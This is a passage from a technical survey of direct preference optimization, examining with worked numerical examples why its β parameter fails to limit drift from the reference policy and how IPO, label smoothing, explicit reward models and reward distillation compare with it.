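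Let m be the total probability of the labelled pair. For every m between 0 and 1, the policy (10m/11, m/11, 1 − m) minimises the loss. At other values of β, the required ratio between the pair's probabilities is 10^(1/β) instead of 10, but m can still take any value between 0 and 1. Even a very large β doesn't fix m. It brings the required ratio close to 1, but the reference policy and a policy with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 both have a ratio of 1. Both policies have a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693 at every β.

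The freedom comes from cancelling Z, the normalising sum over every possible answer, in the derivation of the loss. What disappears with Z is any statement about the third answer's reward. Policy A is the RLHF optimum at β = 1 if the third answer's reward exceeds the first's by 0.59, and policy B is the optimum if it exceeds it by 5.29. The judgments are compatible with either reward. (With any fixed, finite reward for the third answer, the RLHF objective has one optimum, because it measures the KL over all answers.)

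More labels only slightly reduce the model's freedom to put probability on answers absent from the data. Comparisons that link k answers to a prompt, directly or through a chain, determine k − 1 independent ratios between their probabilities, but not their total probability. Labels can cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens.

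### Optimal policies that avoid the labelled answers

Azar and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix for identity preference optimization (IPO), their alternative to DPO. IPO uses a squared error to train each margin towards a finite target, so the margins stay finite even when one answer always wins. The reference policy in the example is uniform over three answers, but the distribution that supplies answers for labelling draws the first two with equal probability and never draws the third. Infinitely many policies then minimise the loss, because it fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the first two answers. If the first answer always wins and IPO's coefficient τ is 1, that ratio is e^0.5, about 1.65. The policies (0.5, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) are therefore equally good under the loss. A finite target for the margin does not constrain the probability of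 the third answer.

The proof that IPO has a unique optimum excludes this case by assuming that the labelling distribution and the reference policy cover the same answers. That assumption concerns which answers could be sampled, but a finite dataset contains only the answers that were. The loss on that dataset can therefore have many minimisers, even when labellers judge samples from the reference policy itself.

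When preferences are also certain, the two problems combine. Fisch and colleagues describe the result in Corollary 1, which keeps the assumptions of their Proposition 1 (disjoint pairs and one parameter per answer) and adds that the reference policy gives every answer a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimiser of the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected answer zero probability and every preferred answer more than zero. Any positive probability is enough, so a global minimiser can give each preferred answer a probability of 10^(−12) and put the rest on answers absent from the data.

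As before, a softmax policy can only approach such a minimiser. In the three-answer example, the policy (ε, ε², 1 − ε − ε²) has a margin of log(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks to 0. The loss for a pair that the first answer always wins therefore goes to 0 at every β. The preferred answer's probability also goes to 0, but more slowly than the rejected answer's.

Fisch and colleagues credit a related result to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which showed that the DPO loss on a finite dataset has minima that assign probability to outputs outside the data. All these results describe policies that the loss permits. Whether training reaches one depends on the path it takes from the reference policy.

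### Where training moves the probability

In a tabular softmax policy, the gradient of h is +1 for the preferred answer's parameter (its *logit*), −1 for the rejected answer's and 0 for all others. Gradient descent therefore raises the preferred answer's logit by some amount s, lowers the rejected answer's by s and leaves the others unchanged.

Starting from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), a margin of log 10 requires s to be 1.15. This multiplies the first answer's weight by √10 and divides the second's by √10, so the weights become 1.265, 0.126 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.795, 0.079 and 0.126. The probability of the off-data answer has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.126, and the policy is very different from policy B, although the loss is the same.

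The third answer's final probability depends on where training starts. Suppose we start training from (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) but still compute the margin against the original reference policy. The initial loss is again 0.693, and the same changes in the logits produce (0.031, 0.003, 0.966). No term in the loss pulls the third answer's probability back towards 0.2. In both runs, β affects only how far apart the first two logits move.

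Off-data responses can also gain probability in a tabular policy if the rejected answer starts out more likely than the preferred one. For example, if the preferred, rejected and off-data answers have reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, a margin of log 10 moves them to 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27. The rejected answer loses more probability than the preferred answer gains, and the off-data answer gets the difference. But the preferred answer's probability always rises, both in absolute terms and relative to every off-data response, and the off-data responses keep their proportions to one another. Training can lower the preferred answer's probability, or favour particular off-data responses, only if the answers share parameters.

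### A leak through shared words

Fisch and colleagues show how sharing can do this in a bag-of-words model, where an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. For example, suppose the vocabulary has four words, "please", "now", "wait" and "here", all equally likely at the start, and each answer has three words. Labellers prefer "please wait here" to "now wait here".

The words that the two answers share cancel out of the margin. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight of "please", lowers that of "now" by the same amount and leaves the weights of "wait" and "here" unchanged. But the preferred answer also contains those two words, and their probabilities fall as "please" takes a larger share of the total probability. The table shows what happens as the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow.

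| Factor by which the odds have grown | "please wait here" | "now wait here" | "please please please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0055 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.0056 | 0.00006 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00000001 | 0.94 |

The margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows throughout training. The preferred answer's probability rises slightly at first and then falls almost to zero, while most of the probability moves to a string that no labeller saw.

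Two propositions describe this pattern. Under Proposition 2, gradient descent never raises a particular upper bound on the preferred answer's probability, obtained by replacing the sum in the normalising constant with its largest term. In the example, this bound starts at 1 and falls to 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0001 in the later rows. The probability itself can still rise early on, as in the second row, because the bound doesn't restrict it much until the bound is low.

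According to Proposition 3, the probability goes to a string that repeats one word for the whole length. This is the word whose count in the preferred answer most exceeds its count in the rejected answer. The string's log-probability grows relative to the preferred answer's in proportion to the total change in the weights. Here, "please please please" is more probable than the preferred answer by exactly the factor in the first column.

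The same thing happens when preferences are uncertain and the target is finite. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer "please wait here", a level of agreement found in many real datasets. At β = 1, the optimal odds factor is 4, and the preferred answer reaches its highest probability, 0.022. At β = 0.1, the factor is about a million. The preferred answer's probability falls to roughly one in a million, while that of "please please please" is 0.994.

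So β does affect off-data responses in this model, because the shared weights tie them to the margin. But this effect is only a by-product of how far training goes, and other weights would give the same loss. If "please" had a probability of 0.330, "now" 0.0033 and the other two words a third each, the odds factor would be 100, as in the third row of the table, but the preferred answer would have a probability of 0.037 instead of 0.0056. Gradient descent doesn't reach this solution because the labels don't push it to change "wait" or "here".

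The leak also depends on the overlap between the two answers. Suppose the rejected answer is "now go there", with six words in the vocabulary. All three words of the preferred answer then gain weight together, and its probability climbs from 1/216 towards 1/27 without ever falling. (Proposition 2 as printed claims that the bound strictly decreases whenever the word counts differ in more than one place. This pair is a counterexample, since the bound stays at 1.)

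A language model chooses each word based on the preceding ones, so it won't necessarily start repeating "please". But an update probably still acts on whatever distinguishes the two answers, and any other string with the same features gains as well.

### The same leak in small networks

Two groups looked for this effect in networks with few enough possible answers to list them all. Yan and colleagues built the policy described earlier, which has four prompts and ten answers. For every prompt, two of the ten answers never appeared in the preference data. The other eight began with a probability of 0.12 each, which left about 0.02 for each absent answer. Early in training, the preferred answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later, the preferred answers also lost probability, and the absent answers gained it.

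Less probability moved to answers absent from the data when the labelled answers were likely under the starting policy. Yan and colleagues compared initial probabilities of 0.12, to imitate answers sampled from the model itself, with 0.02, to imitate answers from elsewhere. When both the preferred and the rejected answers started at 0.12, the best answer reached a probability of about 0.6 and little probability moved to absent answers.

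Yan and colleagues explain why probability moves to absent answers by comparing two derivatives of the loss. The derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is larger in magnitude than the one for the preferred answer by the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l). This ratio grows without bound as the rejected answer becomes rare, and they conclude that training then only suppresses rejected answers. The calculation is correct, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it also holds for a tabular policy. There the gradients on the two logits are equal and opposite however rare the rejected answer becomes, and the preferred answer keeps gaining probability. The second part of their explanation accounts for the difference. The two answers tend to share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

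In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on eight prompts and eight possible answers, with preference pairs that covered only some of the answers to each prompt. In one highlighted example, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and optimised against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The reward model also scored some uncovered answers too highly, but the explicit KL penalty kept their probabilities low. These are selected examples from one small run, so they show that DPO can raise the probability of uncovered answers, but not how often it does.

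### What coverage can guarantee

Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy RLHF can reach from a dataset minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach every policy that minimises it. Their counterexample has three answers, a reference policy that never gives the third, and one recorded comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9. RLHF can't produce this policy, because putting any probability on an answer that the reference never gives makes the reverse KL infinite.

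The counterexample depends on that zero probability. A language model gives every string some probability, so DPO and RLHF permit the same set of policies. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss has an implicit reward that fits the comparisons as well as any reward can, and RLHF with that reward would return the same policy. The two methods therefore differ only in how they choose a policy from the set.

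Song and colleagues raise a different objection to the same construction, which is that it assumes a deterministic preference, and hence an unbounded reward, and allows DPO's implicit reward to be wrong by any amount on the third answer. Their own result on global coverage, described in the first section, makes neither assumption.

Global coverage technically holds for a language model with a length limit, but its constant C is enormous. C is the largest factor by which any policy can multiply an answer's reference probability. A policy can put all its probability on a single answer, so C must be at least 1/π_ref(y) for the least likely answer y. With 10^470 possible answers, at least one has a reference probability of 10^(−470) or less, so C is at least 10^470, and a guarantee with a constant that large rules out nothing in practice.

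The constant in the weaker condition for online RLHF is always finite, but Song and colleagues point out that it can also be exponentially large. With a KL limit of ε, an answer that has probability π(y) under the trained policy can be up to exp(ε/π(y)) times as likely as under the reference. For a limit of 1 and an answer given 1% of the time, this factor is e^100. A small KL therefore limits how much probability moves in total, but still allows a rare, badly judged answer to reach a noticeable probability.

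Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the implicit reward in Song and colleagues' counterexample. That reward is close to the truth on the data, but it belongs to a policy far from the reference. The doubt is fair, and it applies equally to policy B and to Corollary 1.

Their own example concerns the minimiser that DPO does find. The reference policy is uniform over three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. Most comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third.

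To see the effect in numbers, suppose that all of them are, which makes the best answer an off-data response. The first answer has a reward 1 higher than the third, so the loss is lowest at θ = 1/β:

| β | First answer (reward 1) | Second answer (reward 2) | Third answer (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.97 |
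| 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference at both values of β, even with unlimited noisy labels. A larger β reduces the damage but can't turn it into an improvement. If all three pairs were equally common, θ would be negative and the second answer would gain probability. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the failure also occurs when labellers compare every pair, if they compare the first answer with the third much more often than the other pairs.

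This is nearly the opposite of the three-answer example at the start of the section, where the loss did not constrain the unlabelled answer. Here one parameter determines all three probabilities, so β strongly constrains the response absent from the data, but the model extrapolates in the wrong direction.

### Off-data drift in language models

Labelled answers hold a large share of the probability in the toy examples, but very little on real prompts. If two labelled answers of ordinary length each have a probability of e^(−100), responses absent from the data already hold all but about 10^(−43) of the total. Training therefore can't move much probability from the labelled answers to the absent responses. The change that matters for a language model is in the probabilities of the absent responses relative to one another.

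The probabilities of preferred and rejected answers often both fall during DPO training, an observation Yan and colleagues trace to runs by Mitchell in 2023. Other strings must gain the probability these answers lose, but the amount could be negligible. The fall is better evidence that updates to one string also affect similar strings than a measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.

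Raising the probability of responses outside the data is not always bad. A model that only repeated its training answers would be useless, so DPO is supposed to change the probabilities of text that nobody labelled. Song and colleagues argue that when all the labelled answers are mediocre, it is desirable for the probabilities of both answers in a pair to fall, because a model with suitable shared structure can extrapolate to better answers outside the data. The loss is equally low whether better or poorer answers gain that probability, and they add that without such structure, DPO can raise the probability of poor answers by mistake.

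Yan and colleagues tested how the source of the labelled answers affects the quality of the trained model's solutions, using Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In one set of pairs, they sampled eight solutions per problem from the model itself, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. In the other, the preferred answers were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected answers came from another model, Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 graded the trained models' solutions out of 5, and the table gives the share with full marks.

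| Source of preferred answers | Source of rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| The model itself | The model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Elsewhere | The model itself | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| The model itself | Elsewhere | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs from the model itself worked best at both sizes. This fits the coverage argument, since such pairs label the kind of text the model is likely to write. The other results were less consistent across sizes. Taking both answers from elsewhere was the worst choice for the smaller model and the second best for the larger one. The sources also differ in solution quality, so coverage isn't the only thing that varies. Xu and colleagues likewise found, on a safety dataset, that DPO did better when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs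 and the preference data.

These results are from 2024 and cover models that are now old. The same is true of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which tested models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It found consistent over-optimisation, where continued optimisation makes the output worse, across different KL budgets for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third loss that trains directly on pairs. If infinite margins were the only problem, IPO's finite targets should have protected it better.

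More recent measurements show that β can still limit off-data drift in practice. Kruzhilov's sweep with Qwen3-4B, described in the previous section, estimated the reverse KL from answers that the trained model wrote itself, almost none of which can have been in the preference data or had a term in the loss. Above the peak, drift still fell steadily as β rose, most likely because a larger β kept the weights closer to where they started, and the same weights produce every answer.

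This may be why the usual description of β survives. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still write in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* that DPO "implicitly incorporates the KL regularization with strength β". They add a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations, but they compute this penalty, like the DPO loss, on the labelled answers, so it also affects other text only through shared weights. In Kruzhilov's runs, the indirect effect through shared weights was enough to keep the KL small at a high β, though its strength varies with the training set-up. Song and colleagues tested a more direct constraint by adding to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the model. In summarising Reddit posts, their model had a lower reverse KL than DPO and a higher win rate with GPT-4 as the judge.

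## Would a separate reward model keep beta effective?

RLHF uses β only in its second stage, when reinforcement learning maximises the fitted reward under a KL penalty. Because the penalty is an actual term in that objective, β can work in RLHF even where it fails in DPO, but only if the fitted reward is finite. One-sided data does not ensure that it is.

### Fitting the reward does not avoid the divergence

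For a tabular policy, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to the recorded judgments. Azar and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

A reward model fitted to the same one-sided data also diverges. If one answer always wins and the reward gap is Δ, the loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which keeps falling as Δ grows. Reaching the lowest possible loss would require an infinite gap, and the second stage would then fail at every β, as DPO does.

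Reward gaps are, if anything, easier to drive to infinity in a neural reward model than in a language model. A reward model usually ends in a linear layer that turns the network's internal features into a single score, so doubling that layer's weights doubles every reward gap. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up this layer keeps lowering the loss. A language model is not guaranteed to have an equivalent way to keep widening its reward gaps.

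### A gap that stays finite

In practice, developers stop training the reward model, or regularise it, well before its scores become extreme. Azar and colleagues say that reward models are underfitted when the recorded preference probabilities are all 0 or 1, and that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference. They cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, on the importance of regularising the reward function. They did not train a separate reward model in their own experiments. The HH-RLHF reward models described earlier, which were well calibrated after one epoch, are consistent with their account.

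Adding a simple regularisation penalty, (λ/2) · Δ², to the reward model's loss keeps the optimal reward gap Δ finite on a pair that one answer always wins. The loss is then smallest where σ(−Δ) = λΔ. With λ = 0.0158, the gap is 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of winning. Reducing λ by a factor of ten raises the gap only to about 4.9.

Once the reward gap Δ is fixed, the RLHF optimum has a margin of Δ/β. A gap of 3 gives a margin of 3 at β = 1 and 30 at β = 0.1, so β again affects the result. But a margin of 30 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 10 trillion. Keeping the change within a factor of 100 would require a β of at least 0.65.

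Fisch and colleagues argue that any real-valued reward model avoids DPO's degenerate optima, because it implies a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. But a DPO model also has finite implicit rewards at every step of training, so this property alone doesn't distinguish the two methods. They differ under further training, since more reinforcement learning on a fixed, finite reward brings the policy closer to a finite optimum, while more DPO training on unanimous labels keeps widening the margin.

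DPO can stop early too, but then β has a less predictable effect. Suppose DPO is trained by plain gradient descent until ct = 10,000 on the idealised pair from the section on early stopping, in which one answer always wins. A reward gap trained for the same time reaches Δ = 9.2, and reinforcement learning then uses that gap at every β.

| β | Margin after DPO | Margin at the RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|
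| 0.01 | 44 | 921 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 92 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.92 |

Raising β tenfold always divides the RLHF margin by ten, whereas DPO's margin hardly changes between 0.01 and 0.1. Yet at both of these values, the RLHF optimum is further from the reference on this pair than the DPO run is. A separate reward model makes the effect of β predictable, but a small β still lets the policy move far from the reference. The result also depends on when reward training stopped, because the reward gap keeps growing with further steps.

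The distinction between limiting the reward and limiting the policy also matters in theory. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO and related methods under the assumption that the log-ratio margin lies between −R and R. It treats early stopping as a restriction on which policies training can reach. Under plain gradient descent, for example, stopping early limits how far the weights can move from their starting values.

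This assumption keeps the margins finite, but β still doesn't control them. If one answer always wins, the best margin within the allowed range is R at every β. If the limit R applies to the reward gap instead, the RLHF margin is at most R/β. So a developer who caps the reward can still use β to set how far the policy moves, whereas a cap on the DPO margin sets that distance regardless of β.

Training the reward model first also lets a developer inspect its reward gaps on held-out pairs and use them to choose β before policy training starts. In DPO, the implicit rewards and the policy change together.

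### A penalty on the model's own outputs

RLHF also differs from DPO by penalizing drift on the answers the current policy generates. An answer that no labeller saw can therefore incur a penalty as soon as the policy starts to produce it.

In the three-answer example from the previous section, the reference policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and labellers compared only the first two answers, with a fitted reward gap of log 10. Suppose the reward model scores the three answers log 10, 0 and 0. At β = 1, reweighting the reference by exponentiated reward gives weights of 4, 0.4 and 0.2, which normalize to about (0.870, 0.087, 0.043). This is the only optimal policy for these scores. The table compares it with policies A and B, which had the same DPO loss.

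| Policy | Probabilities | Average reward | Reverse KL | RLHF objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Policy A | (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) | 1.15 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Policy B | (0.01, 0.001, 0.989) | 0.02 | 1.54 | −1.52 |
| RLHF optimum | (0.870, 0.087, 0.043) | 2.00 | 0.48 | 1.53 |

All three trained policies have a margin of log 10, so they have the same DPO loss. Both A and B score lower on the RLHF objective than the untrained reference. Policy B does worst because it almost always gives the third answer, which gets no reward and incurs a penalty of 1.60 each time.

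The penalty can also correct a policy that has already drifted. In the earlier example, DPO training that began at (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) left the third answer with a probability of 0.966. The RLHF optimum doesn't depend on the starting point, so if reinforcement learning reaches it, the third answer's probability falls to 0.043.

### Where the missing rewards come from

The score of 0 for the third answer was an assumption. The comparisons give no information about that answer, so its score has to come from the reward model's starting values or from parameters it shares with other answers.

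If the reward model has one free score per answer and all scores start at 0, it leads to the same policy as DPO. Gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second by equal amounts until they are 1.15 and −1.15, and leaves the third at 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy for these scores is (0.795, 0.079, 0.126), which DPO also reached from the reference policy in the previous section.

A neural reward model extrapolates from shared features and can be badly wrong about answers unlike those in the data. In the next table, the first two scores stay at log 10 and 0 while the third varies.

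| Score of the third answer | Its probability at β = 1 | Its probability at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

If the third answer is worthless, mistakenly scoring it 5 ruins the policy at β = 1. At β = 10, the same mistake raises the answer's probability only from 0.18 to 0.27. But the larger β also limits how much the policy improves when the scores are right. If the third answer is scored 0, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.87 at β = 1 but only 0.46 at β = 10, barely above its reference probability of 0.4.

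A better reward model would reduce the need for this protection. Fisch and colleagues point out that it can be much larger than the policy, because nobody has to run it after training, whereas DPO's implicit reward model is the policy itself. They also cite earlier findings that explicit reward models are more accurate and generalise better than DPO's implicit ones. But they acknowledge that a single reward model can still lead to degenerate behaviour if it is a poor approximation of human preferences. (They also use such models to train policies offline, a method that belongs with the changes to the loss in the next section.)

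### When the KL penalty is too weak

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the KL penalty is a poor defence against errors of this kind even when every reward is finite. It mainly targets DPO, but the argument also covers RLHF. If the policies DPO can represent are the KL-optimal policies for some set of reward functions, then DPO amounts to fitting a reward from that set by maximum likelihood and returning its KL-optimal policy. Ideal RLHF with the same reward functions returns the same policy.

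Its main example has one prompt, four answers and n comparisons between answers drawn from the reference policy:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Rare and excellent | 1/(2n) | 1 |
| Rare and worthless | 1/(2n) | 0 |
| Common and worthless | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 |

The learner can choose only the true reward function or one that swaps the scores of the two rare answers. The n comparisons involve 2n draws, each with a 1/n chance of giving a rare answer, so the dataset contains neither rare answer with probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n). This is about 12% for n = 10 and approaches 13.5% as n grows. When neither appears, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and the learner is assumed to pick the wrong one.

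The KL-optimal policy multiplies the odds of the rare, worthless answer over the safe one by e^(1/(2β)). Those odds start at 1/n, so the worthless answer becomes the more likely of the two when β falls below 1/(2 log n). For n = 1,000, this threshold is about 0.072. The resulting policies are easy to calculate:

| β | Safe | Rare and worthless | Common and worthless | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
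| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.072 | 0.50 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.43 |
| 0.145 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

A policy that always gave the safe answer would earn 0.5. When β is small, the learned policy instead shifts toward an answer that never appeared in the data, and the safe answer's probability falls even though it is the best labelled answer. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference and keeps giving the common, worthless answer. The paper calls this second problem bias. The penalty fails at small β because the reverse KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Always giving an answer with a reference probability of 1/2,000 has a reverse KL of 7.6, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.38, less than the mistaken reward of 1.

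This prompt alone doesn't show that every β is bad. Setting β to 1/log n, or 0.145 here, leaves a shortfall of 1/(√n + 2), which is 0.03 for 1,000 comparisons and shrinks quickly with more data. The full proof adds a second prompt, where the safe answer beats the others by only log 2/(2 log n), about 0.05 for n = 1,000. The policy needs a small β to learn to give that answer reliably, and at any β above the threshold it does so at most two-thirds of the time. A β large enough to limit the mistake on the first prompt is therefore too large to use the good information on the second.

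The paper writes out the proof for a variant of DPO with an added fine-tuning term. The proof shows that the shortfall relative to always choosing the safe answer is at least 1/16 when β is below the threshold and at least log 2/(16 log n) when β is above it, where n is the number of comparisons. Each bound holds with a probability of at least 0.06. Halving the second bound requires squaring n. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, covered in the next section, does better on this problem.

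These are worst-case results, and the problem changes with n. For 1,000 comparisons, the second bound is only about 0.006. The loss also occurs only if the learner breaks the tie between the reward functions by picking the wrong one. If it picked at random, the two rare answers would be worth 0.5 on average, the same as the safe answer. The example therefore shows the risk of a bad outcome more than a worse average, although giving the safe answer a slightly higher reward would create an average loss too.

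Experiments in the same paper support the concern about a small β. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. At β = 0.05, the win rate against a baseline fell from 55.8% after one epoch to 38.0% after four. At β = 0.005, it fell from 14.7% to 0.5%. The experiments used only these two values, so they don't test the drawbacks of a large β. They also don't include a comparison with RLHF using a separate reward model.

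### Why beta still matters in that example

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* assumes that all true rewards lie between 0 and some finite R_max. The probability of any answer under the KL-optimal policy can then differ from its reference value by at most a factor of e^(R_max/β). In the four-answer example, R_max is 1, so no answer beats another more than 73% of the time. At β = 10, every probability stays within about 11% of its reference value, however wrong the learned reward is. A large enough β always keeps the policy near the reference, and the paper's criticism concerns the drawbacks of doing so.

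When one answer is certain to win, R_max is infinite and the factor is unlimited at every β. An underfitted reward model keeps the scores finite, so the factor is bounded again, with a limit that depends on how long the reward model trained. If its scores span 9.2, as in the idealised run above, β must be 9.2 times as large as it would be for scores between 0 and 1 to give the same guarantee.

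## Which changes to the loss make beta count again?

DPO fails to restrain the model in two cases. A pair in which the same answer always wins has no finite target margin, and an answer absent from the data has no term in the loss. Many of the proposed changes fix only one of these failures, so their results are also evidence about which failure matters more.

### Finite targets for one-sided pairs

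Identity preference optimization (IPO) takes win rates, rather than their log-odds, as rewards. To turn this into a loss on labelled pairs, Azar and colleagues count each pair twice. The margin of the winner over the loser has a target of 1/τ, and the margin of the loser over the winner has a target of 0. The two squared errors add up to

(h − 1/τ)² + h² = 2 · (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant,

so IPO regresses every margin to 1/(2τ). If a margin overshoots, the loss pulls it back, which DPO never does on a pair with a unanimous label. In the two-answer example with a uniform reference policy, A's optimal probability is σ(0.5/τ). This is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10, where DPO gives 1 every time.

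Label smoothing keeps the DPO loss but treats every label as wrong with some small probability ε:

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βh) − ε · log σ(−βh).

The smoothed loss is the expected loss for a preference probability of 1 − ε, so its minimum is finite, at (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε). β therefore limits the change in the model again, but a small β still allows a very large change. With ε = β = 0.1, the minimum is at about 22, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 3.5 billion. Keeping that factor within 100 at the same ε would take a β of at least 0.48.

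The next table shows the target margin at different shares of votes for the preferred answer. Dividing the margin by β for the first two methods, or by τ for IPO, gives h.

| Share of votes | DPO | Smoothed DPO, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.20 | 0.50 |

Both changes remove the jump at unanimity but not the sampling error behind it. With a single judgment, IPO still sets the full target of 0.5/τ, even if most people would have chosen the other answer.

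Smoothing also works when several answers share a prompt. It credits the loser of each comparison with a fraction ε of a win, so every recorded win has a return chain and a tabular policy has a finite fit. The value of ε is harder to justify. If crowdworkers label the comparisons, ε could represent their error rate, but if a reliable checker labels mathematical answers, ε only caps the margin.

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the target separately for each pair. They fit a trial DPO model on some of the labels and use others to calibrate which outcomes of a new comparison are plausible. If only one outcome is plausible, the loss is lowest when the implied win probability is 1 − ε, where ε depends on two error levels that the developer picks. For positive margins, this loss is identical to label smoothing. If both outcomes are plausible, the target margin is 0. Liu and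 colleagues prove that in some problems this caution leaves a bias that more unlabelled training prompts can't remove. In their main language-model experiment, which used rankings of six answers, pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO.

### When more evidence narrows the gap

Fisch and colleagues object to the way IPO combines comparisons. IPO sets the same target margin, 1/(2τ), for every comparison. Suppose labellers prefer a to b and b to c. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts a ahead of c by 1/τ. If the labellers also judge that a beats c, the three targets conflict even though the judgments agree, and the least-squares compromise cuts a's lead over c to 2/(3τ). With a chain of ten answers, adding all the implied comparisons cuts the lead of the first over the last from 4.5/τ to 0.9/τ. One would expect consistent extra evidence to increase these leads.

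The objection describes what happens accurately, but IPO's objective prescribes the smaller lead. Suppose a always beats b and c, b always beats c, and opponents are drawn uniformly from the three answers. Then a wins 5/6 of the time and c wins 1/6, counting an answer drawn against itself as half a win. The prescribed lead of a over c is the gap of 2/3 divided by τ, which IPO produces when it has all three comparisons and overshoots when one is missing.

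The effect is not limited to squared error. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, the same extra judgment cuts a's lead over c from 4.39/β to 3.27/β. Fisch and colleagues report, however, that their pessimistic DPO, which adds a KL penalty to the loss, barely changes when they add the comparison.

### Taking the target from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal is reward distillation. They first train an ordinary reward model and then fit the policy to its scores with the loss

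(r(y_1) − r(y_2) − βh)²,

where h is the margin of y_1 over y_2. The target is the reward gap divided by β, as in RLHF, but training needs no reinforcement learning. A developer can compute all the scores once, in advance. IPO is the special case in which every labelled pair has the same reward gap. Distillation can instead set a wide margin for a clear improvement and a narrow one for a trivial difference, if the reward model can tell them apart. The target is only as finite as the reward model, which itself has to stop early or have some regularisation.

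None of these finite targets determines how much probability the policy gives to unlabelled answers. IPO, smoothed DPO and distillation on a single pair all depend on the policy only through h. In the earlier three-answer example, with reference policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), each therefore has the same loss for policies A and B, although A gives the third answer a probability of 0.45 and B gives it 0.989.

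Distillation can avoid this problem because its pairs need no human labels. If the reward model scores the three answers log 10, 0 and 0, and we add a pair that contains the third answer, the only minimiser at β = 1 is (0.870, 0.087, 0.043), the RLHF optimum. Fisch and colleagues prove the general result for any finite reward function, provided that the reference policy gives every answer some probability and the training pairs cover all combinations of answers. No real dataset covers every combination, but a developer can at least sample extra answers from the model and score them. The simplest version of distillation adds no extra answers because it reuses the preference pairs.

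### Penalties on the rest of the distribution

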